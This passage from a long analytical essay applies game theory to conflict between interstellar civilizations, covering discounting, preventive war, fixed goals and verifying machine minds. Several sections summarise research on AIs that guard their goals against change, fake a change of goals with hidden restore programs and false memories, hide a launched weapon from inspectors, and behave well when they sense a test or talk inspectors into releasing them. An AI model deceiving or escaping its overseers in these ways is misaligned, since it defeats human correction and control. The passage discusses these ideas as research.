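With δ at zero and ρ at one in 10,000, the neighbour in the table would take away only about 1 percent of the future the civilization could otherwise expect, so removing it is not worth a 7 percent loss. A civilization that faces many dangers it can't remove therefore gains little from removing one neighbour, however patient it is.

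The argument also depends on the danger never ending. If the neighbour is dangerous for 10,000 years and harmless afterwards, the total risk is about 1 percent even with no discounting. Dam also finds that the case for a strike weakens over long horizons when unobserved parties may act, a result covered in the section on superintelligence.

### Reciprocity across light years

Patience also gives neighbours a reason to treat each other well. Imagine two civilizations that send each other useful discoveries, or that each keep their probes out of the other's territory. Either could cheat, and the other would find out and stop cooperating. The standard way to study this is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same players repeat indefinitely. Three payoffs matter:

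- *T*, the temptation, is what a player gets in one round by cheating while the other cooperates.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both cheat.

A player who cheats gains *T* − *R* once. If the other side then refuses to cooperate ever again, the cheater loses *R* − *P* in every later round. Let *d* be the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Cooperation can last if

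*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5, so each side must value the next round at least half as much as the current one.

Between stars, a round is very long. A civilization that cheats a neighbour 100 light years away keeps the gains for 200 years before any response can reach it. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the discount factor over 200 years is 0.135, far below the threshold, so the threat of a response does not deter cheating. At a rate of one in a million a year, the factor is 0.9998, well above the threshold. With these payoffs, a civilization can sustain reciprocity with neighbours up to about 35 light years away if it discounts at 1 percent, and up to about 350,000 light years away, several times the width of the galaxy, if it discounts at one in a million.

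This partly answers an objection in the previous section, that neighbours 100 light years apart meet too rarely for cooperation to evolve. They may still meet often enough for cooperation to be a sensible choice if both are patient and expect to survive.

Experimental evidence from humans supports the basic mechanism, commonly called the shadow of the future, by which later encounters influence present behaviour. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play Prisoner's Dilemmas in which chance decided after each round whether the game would continue. A higher chance of continuing significantly reduced opportunism, by close to the amount that theory predicts.

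But patience only makes cooperation possible and doesn't guarantee it. The general results on repeated games are called folk theorems, and Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, explain that when the future matters enough, the set of stable outcomes is essentially unrestricted. These outcomes include permanent mutual hostility, so two very patient civilizations that have always treated each other as enemies may have no reason to stop.

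A more serious problem is that the victim of a successful first strike can't stop cooperating, because it no longer exists. Suppose that peace gives each side *R* per round forever, that a strike succeeds with probability *s*, and that the winner gets *W* per round from then on while a failed attacker gets nothing. Attacking is better than peace when

*sW* > *R*

The discount factor cancels out because the benefits of both options last forever and patience increases them in the same proportion. If *R* is 3 and *W* is 5, an attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 60 percent, whether the attacker thinks in decades or in aeons. So a long horizon discourages a civilization from stealing its neighbour's ideas but not from destroying the neighbour. A low *W* would discourage an attack. A machine that has no use for its neighbour's star and would miss the exchange of discoveries might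 find *W* to be smaller than *R*, in which case even a perfectly reliable strike isn't worthwhile.

### When victory lasts

Several economists have studied conflicts in which the winner keeps its advantage, and found that valuing the future more can make conflict worse. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modelled a conflict over time in which both sides wasted more when they valued the future more. Waste also rose with the resources they started with, the rate at which those could grow, and the effectiveness of conflict. The two sides in that model could not settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) allowed settlement in a model with a fixed last period, and found that patience still made peace less likely.

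McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, extended the idea to relationships with no fixed end and tested it on people. In their model, two sides compete in every period for a prize, and both must pay for arms even when they agree to share it. A fight destroys part of that period's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner takes the whole prize in every later period and never has to arm again. Fighting therefore has a price today and a benefit that lasts, and the more the players value the future, the better it looks. They fight when the discount factor is above

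damage from fighting / (damage from fighting + both sides' spending on arms)

For the experiment, McBride and Skaperdas recruited 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and paired each with a series of partners. The prize was 100 points per round, arms took 30 points from each player, and a fight destroyed 30 points. Each player chose once per pairing between "split" and "flip", names used to avoid suggesting a war. If both chose to split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, a random draw picked a winner, who got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round. The other player lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing afterwards.

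A computer decided after each round whether the pairing continued, and the chance of continuing served as the discount factor. Under the formula, the threshold is 30 / (30 + 60), or one third.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from peace / from fighting | Players choosing to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 / 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 / 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 / 155 | 66% | 8% |

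Conflict was much more common when winning could also bring future gains. The difference between the last two rows is too small to be meaningful, and McBride and Skaperdas made no prediction about it, because cautious players might still prefer to split at 0.5. About a quarter of players chose to fight even when it was clearly a losing choice, and one such player could prevent a settlement.

The experiment is good evidence that a long future doesn't automatically favour peace. It is weaker evidence about civilizations, because peace in this game leaves each player with little. Each player spends 30 of its 50 points on arms, so an eliminated player loses only 20 points per round. If arms took 5 points instead of 30, the discount factor needed to justify a fight would rise from one third to 0.75. If they took none, no discount factor would be high enough. Two civilizations that can watch each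 other with a few small instruments have much less to gain from victory than two that must devote most of their industry to defence.

The damage in the game also lasts only one round, so a patient player can almost ignore it. If the winner lost more than 60 percent of the prize in every round, peace would be better at any discount factor. Drawing the attention of an unobserved party could cause such lasting damage. *The Costs of Conflict*, a follow-up to this line of work, adds that cooperation is more likely when a fight between heavily armed sides destroys more than one between lightly armed sides, which seems likely for weapons that could ruin a star system.

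### Striking before a rival grows

In these models the two sides are equal until they fight. Liu's hunter fears instead that a weak neighbour will become strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how this fear can lead to war between two states that know each other's strength exactly and could both do better by dividing what they are fighting over.

Suppose the stronger of two states has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but its rival is growing and the odds will soon be even. Fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake. If the stronger state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of the original total. If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 percent, from a war and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the stronger state at most 55 percent. The rival would promise today to accept a smaller share later, but it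 will have no reason to keep that promise once it has grown. The stronger state knows this, so it attacks.

For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is that the shift in the odds of winning is larger than

*D* / (1 − *D*)

where *D* is the share that fighting destroys. If *D* is a tenth, a shift of more than 11 percentage points leads to war, and the shift in the example is 20. If fighting would destroy a fifth, the shift would have to be more than 25 points, and the same rival could grow up in peace. For civilizations, the losses from a strike's witnesses belong in *D* as well, and they might easily make the difference.

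Patience matters here because the rival can offer concessions in return for its safety only while it is still weak. At most, it can hand over everything it has until the odds shift. A state that discounts the future at 1 percent a year might accept this if the shift takes more than about 20 years, since it cares little about what happens afterwards. A civilization that discounts at one in a million a year would refuse the same offer unless the shift took nearly 200,000 years. It is also hard to see what a young civilization could hand over across 100 light years, apart from knowledge that its older neighbour probably already has.

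Krainin (2015) similarly concludes that persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war even when they are relatively slow, and that the war may come only after some delay. So a neighbour's steady growth over thousands of years might be enough to alarm a patient civilization, even without a technological explosion.

Powell finds the same mechanism when the advantage comes from moving first. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to attack, which in effect shifts power to the rival. If fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake, and a state's chance of winning is more than 11 percentage points higher when it attacks than when its rival does, no agreement between patient states is safe. Interstellar weapons might give the attacker a far larger advantage, particularly if the target can't see them coming.

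The risk of preventive war also depends on what causes the shift in power. Debs and Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, point out that large, rapid shifts seldom come from economic growth. Most come from a state's decision to build up its military, which it can choose not to do. If rivals can see exactly what the state is doing, it won't begin a build-up, because that would provoke an attack, and peace holds. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the other side is building.

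Distance makes this kind of deterrence very difficult. If a civilization 100 light years away can finish its build-up within the 200 years before an attack could arrive, even perfect visibility won't deter it. Deterrence might still work against slow build-ups, and a very patient civilization could easily wait for the evidence.

### Rivals whose fortunes vary

Even when neither side is rising steadily, chance can give each the advantage in turn. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) models this with competing firms that can drive each other into bankruptcy. Each firm's strength varies at random, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war. Wiseman proves that, under certain conditions, if the firms are patient enough, a price war starts almost at once and continues until at most one firm is left. He calls this result an anti-folk theorem.

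Suppose that each of two firms is sometimes strong enough to have a 70 percent chance of winning a price war. A patient firm can wait for such a moment, so neither will accept less than about 70 percent of what a monopolist would earn. Together they want about 140 percent, which is more than the market can provide. They can't both be satisfied for long, and whichever is ahead attacks before it loses its advantage. Wiseman gives historical examples of such wars. In one from the 1820s, Cornelius Vanderbilt's steamboat line cut its fare to zero and offered passengers a free dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed.

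Civilizations might escape this logic in two ways. The first arises when two firms can earn more together than either could alone. In one of Wiseman's examples, the firms sit at opposite ends of a market and each serves the half nearest to it. A monopolist would still serve only its own half, so neither firm gains by bankrupting the other, and the theorem does not apply. Civilizations that stay in their home systems, like Ćirković's city-states, are in a similar position as long as neither endangers the other.

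The other is the arrival of newcomers. A new firm might risk a price war against one established firm but not against several, so each established firm has a reason to keep its rivals in business. This reasoning would protect a civilization's neighbours only if newcomers expected several old civilizations to resist them. That seems doubtful when the old civilizations can't coordinate faster than light, but the possibility gives a living neighbour some value, which belongs in *g* in the strike comparison.

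In *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (2016), Krainin and Wiseman applied similar reasoning to networks of countries whose military strength varies at random. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and spreads quickly through the network, and adding countries has no consistent effect. With limited patience, peace is easier to maintain when countries are equally strong, or when something preserves existing inequalities.

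### At the limits of technology

If physics limits how good weapons, engines and computers can get, a civilization that has reached those limits has nothing important left to invent. Futurists call this technological maturity. Two mature neighbours would not have to fear a technological explosion in each other, because neither could overtake the other with a better weapon. Since a machine civilization could last for millions of years and might reach the limits early, most old neighbours could be mature.

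Maturity would remove one cause of shifting power, but the amount of space each civilization holds would still matter. Suppose two mature civilizations spread into empty space at the same speed, but one starts 100,000 years after the other. The later one holds an eighth as much space 200,000 years after the first began spreading, and about three quarters as much after 1.1 million years. It grows from a minor presence to a near equal without any change in either side's technology. The case for stability is therefore strongest between mature civilizations that have also stopped growing, or that can no longer grow because others surround them.

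If the best possible weapons favour the attacker, maturity makes things worse in one respect, because no future invention will correct the imbalance. Suppose each side would win 80 percent of the time if it attacked first and 20 percent if the other did. By Powell's reasoning, two patient civilizations would be safe from each other only if fighting destroyed more than about 38 percent of what was at stake. Each might also have to stay armed forever. Powell notes that states may fight for this reason alone if the long-run expense of deterring an enemy exceeds the expected loss from trying to eliminate it.

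The motive for preventive war is strongest when only one of the neighbours is mature. A young civilization can catch up with its older neighbour but not surpass it. If its chance of winning a war rises from zero to 50 percent, that shift satisfies Powell's condition unless a war would destroy more than a third of what is at stake. An attack on a much weaker civilization would probably destroy far less, unless somebody else noticed. Catching up might not take long. If civilizations take 10,000 years to mature and then last 100 million, only one in ten thousand of those existing at any moment is still catching up. But Earth is one of them, as is any civilization that has only recently built its first machines.

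A civilization also cannot be certain that nothing is left to discover. Its view of a distant neighbour is always out of date, and it might be wrong about the limits. If it estimates a one-in-a-million chance per year that the neighbour will make a fatal discovery, and discounts the future at the same rate, *h* is again 50 percent.

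## Stable values and whether they can be proved to others

The dangers in the previous section came mostly from what a neighbour might become able to do. Whether it would use its strength against anyone depends on what it wants. A cautious civilization may worry that the neighbour is already hostile, or that it is peaceful now but could turn hostile later, perhaps after a change of rulers or beliefs.

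Evolved creatures have trouble settling either doubt because they can't inspect each other's minds or bind their descendants. A machine civilization might settle the doubt about the future by keeping its goals fixed, and the doubt about the present by letting others read its code. To reach Liu's conclusion, changkun had to rule out both verifiable intentions and enforceable treaties, so a civilization that could offer either could escape the dark forest. Keeping goals fixed looks feasible, but proving to a distant stranger what they are looks much harder.

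### How a machine could keep its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals from change unless someone explicitly counteracts this tendency. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the logic with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the machine considers switching to thumbtacks, it can judge the switch only by the number of paperclips that would result, so the switch will nearly always look like a mistake.

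This reasoning applies to bad goals as well as good ones. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If that is right, an observer can infer very little from a neighbour's intelligence about whether it is peaceful, and can't expect a hostile machine to become less hostile as it gets smarter.

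A machine that wants to keep its goals also needs a way to do it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that advanced AI would let an institution preserve its values for a very long time. The institution could store a complicated set of values digitally, use error correction to keep the record accurate, and spread copies widely enough to survive local disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate interference by an intelligent agent could then disrupt the stored values.

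Error correction is extremely effective against random damage. Suppose a civilization records its goals in a trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. Without correction, about a million bits would be wrong after the first year. If the civilization instead keeps seven copies and once a year resets every bit to the value that most copies hold, an error survives only if at least four of the seven copies of a bit flip in the same year. Over a billion years, the chance of even one such error is about 3 percent with seven copies and about one in eight million with nine.

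These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy and that the goals are stored in a separate file. In a neural network, whatever works as a goal may be spread through the same connections that hold the network's knowledge, so the machine might not be able to keep learning without some risk of changing its goals. A civilization could also preserve the text of its goals perfectly while changing how it interprets them. For example, a rule to protect all persons might mean something different after the civilization invents new kinds of minds. Colonies many light years apart have further trouble staying the same, which a later section covers.

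### What fixed goals do for a worried neighbour

Patient neighbours have the most to gain from value stability. Suppose a civilization has a 2 percent chance of being hostile. If its goals can't change, the chance that it will ever be hostile is also 2 percent, whether over a century or a hundred million years. If its goals can drift, and it has a one-in-ten-million chance of turning hostile each year, the chance that it has been hostile at some point rises to about 3 percent after 100,000 years and 64 percent after ten million.

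In the previous section, a very patient civilization had reason to strike because a small yearly danger added up over time. The danger from a neighbour with fixed goals does not add up this way, at least as far as its motives are concerned. If a hostile neighbour would certainly be fatal and a peaceful one harmless, *h* in the strike comparison stays at 2 percent. With the first section's illustrative values, a strike is worthwhile only if *h* exceeds about 7 percent.

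If a neighbour is certainly hostile, stable goals make it more dangerous. For example, if it will be able to attack in 100,000 years and each year has a one-in-50,000 chance of becoming peaceful for good, there is only about a 14 percent chance that it will still want to attack by then, so waiting may well be wise. If its goals are fixed, it will certainly still want to attack, and waiting achieves nothing. Knowing that a neighbour's goals will never change therefore makes it even more important to find out what they are.

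Fixed goals also don't guarantee fixed behaviour. A machine that only ever wants to prove theorems might trade with its neighbour while trade brings it more computers, then take the neighbour's star once that is safe. To reassure others, a civilization would have to show that its goals rule out attacking even when an attack would be easy and profitable. Very few possible machine goals would do that by themselves.

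### Changing goals on purpose

Omohundro allowed for exceptions to goal preservation, and Miller and colleagues base an objection on one of them. A machine might rewrite its own goals to influence others. If others can see what it wants, they may treat it better after the change. The machine judges the change by its current goals, which a mind with different goals should serve less well, but the better treatment can outweigh that loss.

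Their simplest example is a promise. An AGI offers a person called Alice a reward for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, giving her the reward would gain the AGI nothing, so she doesn't expect to get it and isn't nice. If the AGI visibly changes itself so that it would hate to break its word, Alice believes the promise and the AGI does better, even by its original values. The AGI can make threats believable in the same way. It can also deter blackmail, since nobody gains by threatening a machine that would rather suffer the harm than give in.

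Omohundro's own example was a machine that gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge wastes resources. In the dark forest, such a desire could deter a first strike. In the first section's example, the loss from leaving a neighbour alone was 0.10 and the expected losses from striking came to 0.071, of which 0.05 came from retaliation. If the neighbour's survivors devoted everything they had to destroying the attacker, and succeeded, the loss from retaliation would double, raising the total to 0.121, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. But the desire for revenge deters only attackers who know about it, so it doesn't protect a civilization in hiding.

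Miller and colleagues expect an AGI with no rivals to keep its goals, and one with a few powerful neighbours to change them somewhat. They think an AGI competing desperately with many equals might give up almost everything it once cared about and adopt whatever goals best helped it survive. A civilization alone in its part of the galaxy has nobody to influence by changing its goals. It could therefore keep them for a hundred million years and begin to change them soon after first contact, so a neighbour that had watched it all that time could not safely assume its goals would stay the same.

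Such changes can go badly for the machine that makes them. In one of the paper's stories, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. Then a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer ends up working against its original goal. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that would not serve that goal, but an ally might then wonder how much the original goal still controlled its behavior.

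A machine would do better still by only pretending to change. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that hides a program to restore its old goals later, and that might even give itself false memories so that it doesn't know the program exists. Such an AGI could sincerely tell its neighbours that it had become peaceful, and be wrong. Other civilizations would have reason to look for hidden programs, and so would the AGI, because its new self wouldn't want to change back.

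### Why civilizations that understand each other might still fight

Even if two civilizations overcame these problems and each knew exactly what the other wanted, they could still go to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides would like to keep. They could instead agree beforehand on roughly the division they would expect war to produce.

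Let *p* be the chance that side A would win a war, and let *a* and *b* be what the war would take from A and B, measured as shares of whatever they are disputing. If the winner gets everything, A can expect *p* − *a* from fighting and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both prefer a peaceful division whenever

*p* − *a* < A's share < *p* + *b*

If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and war would do 0.1 of damage to each side, A can expect 0.5 from fighting and B can expect 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. This range widens as war becomes more destructive or as each side has less to gain from winning. If the damage to each side is 0.4, the range runs from 0.2 to 1. City-states like Ćirković's, which want little from their neighbours, should therefore find it easy to reach a settlement.

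The result requires that the two sides can divide the thing in dispute, which shouldn't be hard with stars, planets and energy. If they can't divide it, they could draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did for construction contracts. The result also requires that neither side likes gambling for its own sake (see the section on risk).

If a better deal than war almost always exists, something must stop the two sides from reaching it. Fearon finds two main obstacles, one of which is private information. Suppose A would win with a chance of 0.6 if B is weak but only 0.3 if B is strong, and only B knows which it is. A weak B will settle for 0.3 of the total, but a strong B will fight rather than accept less than 0.6. A can demand 0.4, which B will accept either way, or 0.7, which only a weak B will accept. A strong B will go to war instead, leaving A with an expected 0.2 after the costs of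 war. If A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong, the higher demand brings it 0.6 on average, so A demands 0.7 and ends up at war one time in five.

A strong B would like to announce its strength, but a weak B would make the same announcement, because it would get 0.6 instead of 0.3 if A believed it. Fearon proved that in a closely related game, where B's secret is how much it minds fighting, letting B speak first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

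Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Its leaders knew much more about both armies than the Russians did, and most historians who have studied the case think they would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. The tsar and his advisers refused, believing Japan would not dare attack. Japan couldn't correct this mistake just by saying how good its forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe the claim. Explaining how it planned to win might have convinced them, but would also have made winning harder.

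The other obstacle, which also caused the wars in Powell's model, is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that A wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first and 45 percent if B does, and that war still takes 0.1 from each. A will then attack if it gets less than 0.65, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both.

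Nobody in this example misjudges anyone's motives, and the motives don't change. The same was true of Powell's declining state, which attacked to avoid worse terms later. So a civilization could prove that its goals are fixed, and even that it would never start a war, and still be a target because of the terms it could demand later. It would also have to prove that it will keep a particular promise after the promise no longer serves its interests.

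### Promises written in code

Machines may be able to make promises that people can't. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes the simplest demonstration, which comes from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each hands in a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. Suppose both hand in the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. With the payoffs from the previous section, both players get 3. If one player hands in a different program, the other player's program will cheat, and the player who switched can get at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is stable. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

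In this arrangement, each side discovers a planned betrayal before it acts, so the arrangement doesn't need patience or a second round, as the reciprocity in the previous section does. This makes it relevant to first strikes, which reciprocity could not prevent because a destroyed victim can't punish anyone.

Tennenholtz's rule is fragile because one extra space in the code would make it treat a partner as an enemy, and civilizations that evolved separately would never write identical programs. Caspar Oesterheld later designed a more forgiving program. It usually simulates the other program and copies what it does, but has a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation. Without that chance, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If the chance is 1 percent, the nested simulations, which are structured like a chain of suspicion, stop after about a hundred levels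 on average, and both programs cooperate.

Reading code in this way solves the problem of broken promises more directly than the problem of secret strength. If a strong player can prove its strength, it normally will. Others will then assume that any player who stays silent is not among the strongest, so the next strongest will want to prove their strength too, and so on until nobody has a secret left. But this process can fail when the proof would also reveal something an enemy could use. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from earlier work, inspectors who measure a country's army also learn which of two places is its weak point. Before the inspection, an enemy would not risk attacking either place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Afterwards it can attack the weak one. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, which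 can lead to a war that the inspection would have prevented.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. Each side hands its decisions to a program that reveals that side's secrets only to programs bound to the same agreement. The agreement might be to settle the dispute by a lottery in which each side's odds match its chance of winning a war, and never to use anything else it learns. A program without that commitment faces whatever punishment the others can inflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any efficient outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could expect if the others set out to punish it.

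Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that two AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them send back only the information needed for a bargain. The copies could report each side's strength without revealing its weak point. The two AGIs could also build a successor together whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This resembles De Visscher's merger of two AIs, except that the AGIs would agree beforehand on the merged mind's goals.

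These are results about ideal machines. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe them as an upper limit on cooperation and noted in 2023 that existing systems lacked these abilities. (A later section covers tests in which language models read each other's code.) The theorem also shows only that peaceful outcomes are possible, and two machines might commit to different ones. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that alters itself to be horrified by anything less than 80 dollars out of 100. It would probably get 80 dollars against a flexible opponent, but two such machines facing each other would get nothing. Clifton warns that better ways to make commitments could increase the damage from conflict, because a machine has more reason to make threats if it can make them believable.

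The code itself may also be impossible to understand. Leskelä writes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that early writers on AI safety often pictured advanced minds as elegant programs with clearly written goals, whereas machine learning produces large, messy systems. Leskelä compares these systems to a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. Researchers had a map of the worm's connections and had spent years trying to reproduce its behaviour, but still mostly failed to understand it.

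Advanced machines might rebuild themselves to be easier to read, since a readable mind can make better deals. Leskelä points out that a machine could still cheat by secretly changing something in the outside world before it does so. For example, it might launch a weapon with standing orders and then delete its own record of the launch, so that an inspector could read every line of its code without learning about the weapon.

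Leskelä considers two ways to check promises between minds that can't read each other. They could jointly build a far more capable arbitrator to judge whether each is sincere. Or they could rely on mutual acquaintances, so that if A trusts B and B trusts C, B can vouch for C to A. Neither seems well suited to the dark forest. An arbitrator much more capable than the civilizations around it would itself alarm them, and a network of trust needs some civilizations that already know each other well.

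### Sending a mind across light years

AGIs in one solar system could send inspectors to each other's computers and shipyards. A civilization that receives a mind by radio from 100 light years away can study it for as long as it likes, but it can't inspect the machines that sent it, so it has no direct way to tell whether the mind governs its neighbour or is a harmless decoy.

Cryptography can't prove which program controls a neighbour's weapons. A digital signature shows only that a message came from whoever holds a certain key, and a zero-knowledge proof can show only that a program obeys some rule, without revealing the program.

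However, imperfect inspection can still be useful. With the first section's illustrative values, a strike is justified if the chance that a neighbour is hostile is above 7 percent. Suppose a civilization puts that chance at 10 percent, and the neighbour sends a copy of its mind, which would be genuine if the neighbour is peaceful and forged if it is hostile. If the inspectors can detect half of all forgeries and find nothing wrong with this copy, the chance of hostility falls to about 5 percent, and a strike is no longer justified. But the detection rate is hard to know. Inspectors can test themselves on forgeries made at home, but a neighbour with a million-year head start may be a much better forger.

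The inspection is dangerous for both sides. Naudé's machine civilization attacks by broadcasting malicious code for its victims to download and run, and a mind offered for inspection would be an ideal disguise for such code. Studying the code without running it might not be enough, because Clifton suspects that the willingness of complex civilizations to fight may depend on so many factors that it can only be discovered by running computationally demanding simulations of what they would do. A running mind might realize it was being tested and behave peacefully, or persuade its inspectors to let it out.

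The sender gives a stranger a captive copy of itself. The stranger could test a threat on the copy ten thousand times, adjusting the threat until the copy gives in, before using it on the original.

In Clifton's version, the copies inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires, which would protect both sides if neither could tamper with the computer running the copies. In practice, one side will be closer to the computer. Two civilizations 100 light years apart could build a station for it at the midpoint and each send equipment to guard it. At a tenth of the speed of light, the equipment would take 500 years to arrive, and the result would take another 50 to get back. A civilization that plans over millions of years could easily wait that long, but the technological explosion that Liu's hunter fears could happen in the meantime.

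A copy sent by radio across 100 light years is a century old when it arrives. If the sender's goals are fixed, the copy is still a good guide to what the sender wants, so value stability makes verification much more useful over long distances. But the sender's strength can change, and a century-old description of its weapons may be worthless. Two civilizations that exchange copies could therefore trust each other's motives and still misjudge each other's power, which is enough to cause a war in Fearon's model.

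The delay also weakens program equilibrium, which requires that each side run the program it shows. A civilization could send a cooperative program and replace it before the message arrived. A copy of the sender's whole mind would reveal whether the sender was inclined to do this, but only if the copy was genuine, so the promise to cooperate is only as reliable as the evidence that the copy is real.

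All of these methods begin with contact. Suppose a civilization has found a neighbour that has not found it. It believes there is a 10 percent chance that the neighbour is hostile and a 20 percent chance that the neighbour will eventually find it anyway. If being found by a hostile neighbour is fatal, staying silent carries a 2 percent risk and making contact carries a 10 percent risk. The 2 percent risk is well below the 7 percent threshold for striking, so silence is better than attack. It is also better than contact, unless contact would bring benefits worth at least 8 percent of the civilization's future. Proofs of good intentions are much more useful to two civilizations that have already noticed each other, since neither has a hidden position to lose.

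A civilization could try to keep its location secret by sending its proof from a probe far from home. But the more it hid, the less convincing its proof would be, because the receiver would have a peaceful mind with no known owner and no way to connect it to any particular fleet or star.

A civilization's conduct can give its neighbours some evidence of its values without contact. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI spread across light years to reveal much about its goals involuntarily, because it would have to store its code in many places and would struggle to coordinate a deception. They also suggest that an AGI that takes over on Earth might consider how other AGIs it may meet later will view its treatment of life here.

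Suppose a hostile civilization would attack a weak neighbour at half of its opportunities, and observers see a civilization pass up three such opportunities. If they first put the chance that it was hostile at 10 percent, they should now put it at about 1.4 percent. They should lower their estimate by less if the civilization might have known it was being watched, because a hostile civilization would then have had a reason to wait.

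## How self-copying changes vulnerability and threat

A first strike works only if it destroys everything that could hit back, which is much harder when the target can copy itself. People need air, food and company wherever they go, but a machine civilization could pack its knowledge, its factory designs and perhaps its whole mind into something small enough to send to another star.

### How machines would spread

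Ivliev's 10-kilogram backup probes, traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light, could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. On arrival, a probe would use local materials to repair itself and build whatever it needed. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. Many might be little more than archives, dormant for long periods but able to start building again.

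Biological explorers would probably send robots ahead and settle much later. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) argues that a fully computerized civilization would explore and settle at the same time. Its population would travel on the probes and start building the next ships while settling in.

*The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), a journal editorial, describes self-replicating machines colonizing the galaxy in 24 generations over about a million years, for the price of one or two probes. If every machine makes two copies per generation and keeps working, the population triples each time. After 24 generations, one machine has become about 280 billion, roughly the number of stars in the galaxy.

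### What copies do to a first strike

Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each site, independent of what happens at the others. If there are a thousand sites, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. On average, ten sites would survive.

That chance is *s* in the strike comparison. The table keeps the other illustrative values from the first section, so the attacker expects to lose 0.10 of its future if it leaves the neighbour alone and half of its future if survivors retaliate.

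| Sites | Chance of leaving no survivors (*s*) | Expected loss from retaliation | Total expected loss from striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| 18 | 0.83 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.500 | 0.521 |

Striking is no longer worthwhile once the target has 18 sites. A strike against a thousand sites would be worthwhile only if the attacker missed, on average, no more than about one site in 5,800.

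An advanced civilization would have enough energy to attack with many high-speed projectiles. According to *MAD with Aliens?*, a one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as 0.107 gigatons of TNT, about twice the yield of the largest bomb ever detonated. A thousand such objects would carry about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. A civilization generating 10¹⁷ watts, a little over half of the sunlight that reaches Earth, could produce that much energy in 75 minutes.

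The attacker's main difficulty is knowing where to aim. Korhonen calculates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. With 100,000 civilizations, the information would be almost 900 years old. If the neighbour had kept adding sites during that time, the attacker would not know about the new ones.

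An attacker runs a considerable risk even if it doesn't have a thousand sites to find. According to Korhonen, it must do four things: identify the essential targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any other civilization. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. If it is 90 percent sure, the chance is 34 percent.

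### Retaliation from hidden copies

During the Cold War, submarines gave each side a second strike that the other could not reliably prevent. A dormant copy in the outer reaches of a planetary system, or near a star that nobody has reason to search, could do the same for a machine civilization. It might listen for regular messages from home and wake when they stopped. It could then work out where the attack came from and spend centuries building weapons.

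On Earth, mutual deterrence requires large forces on constant alert, which creates a risk of accidents and sabotage. Korhonen points out that this problem almost disappears when weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, because the victim doesn't have to respond within minutes.

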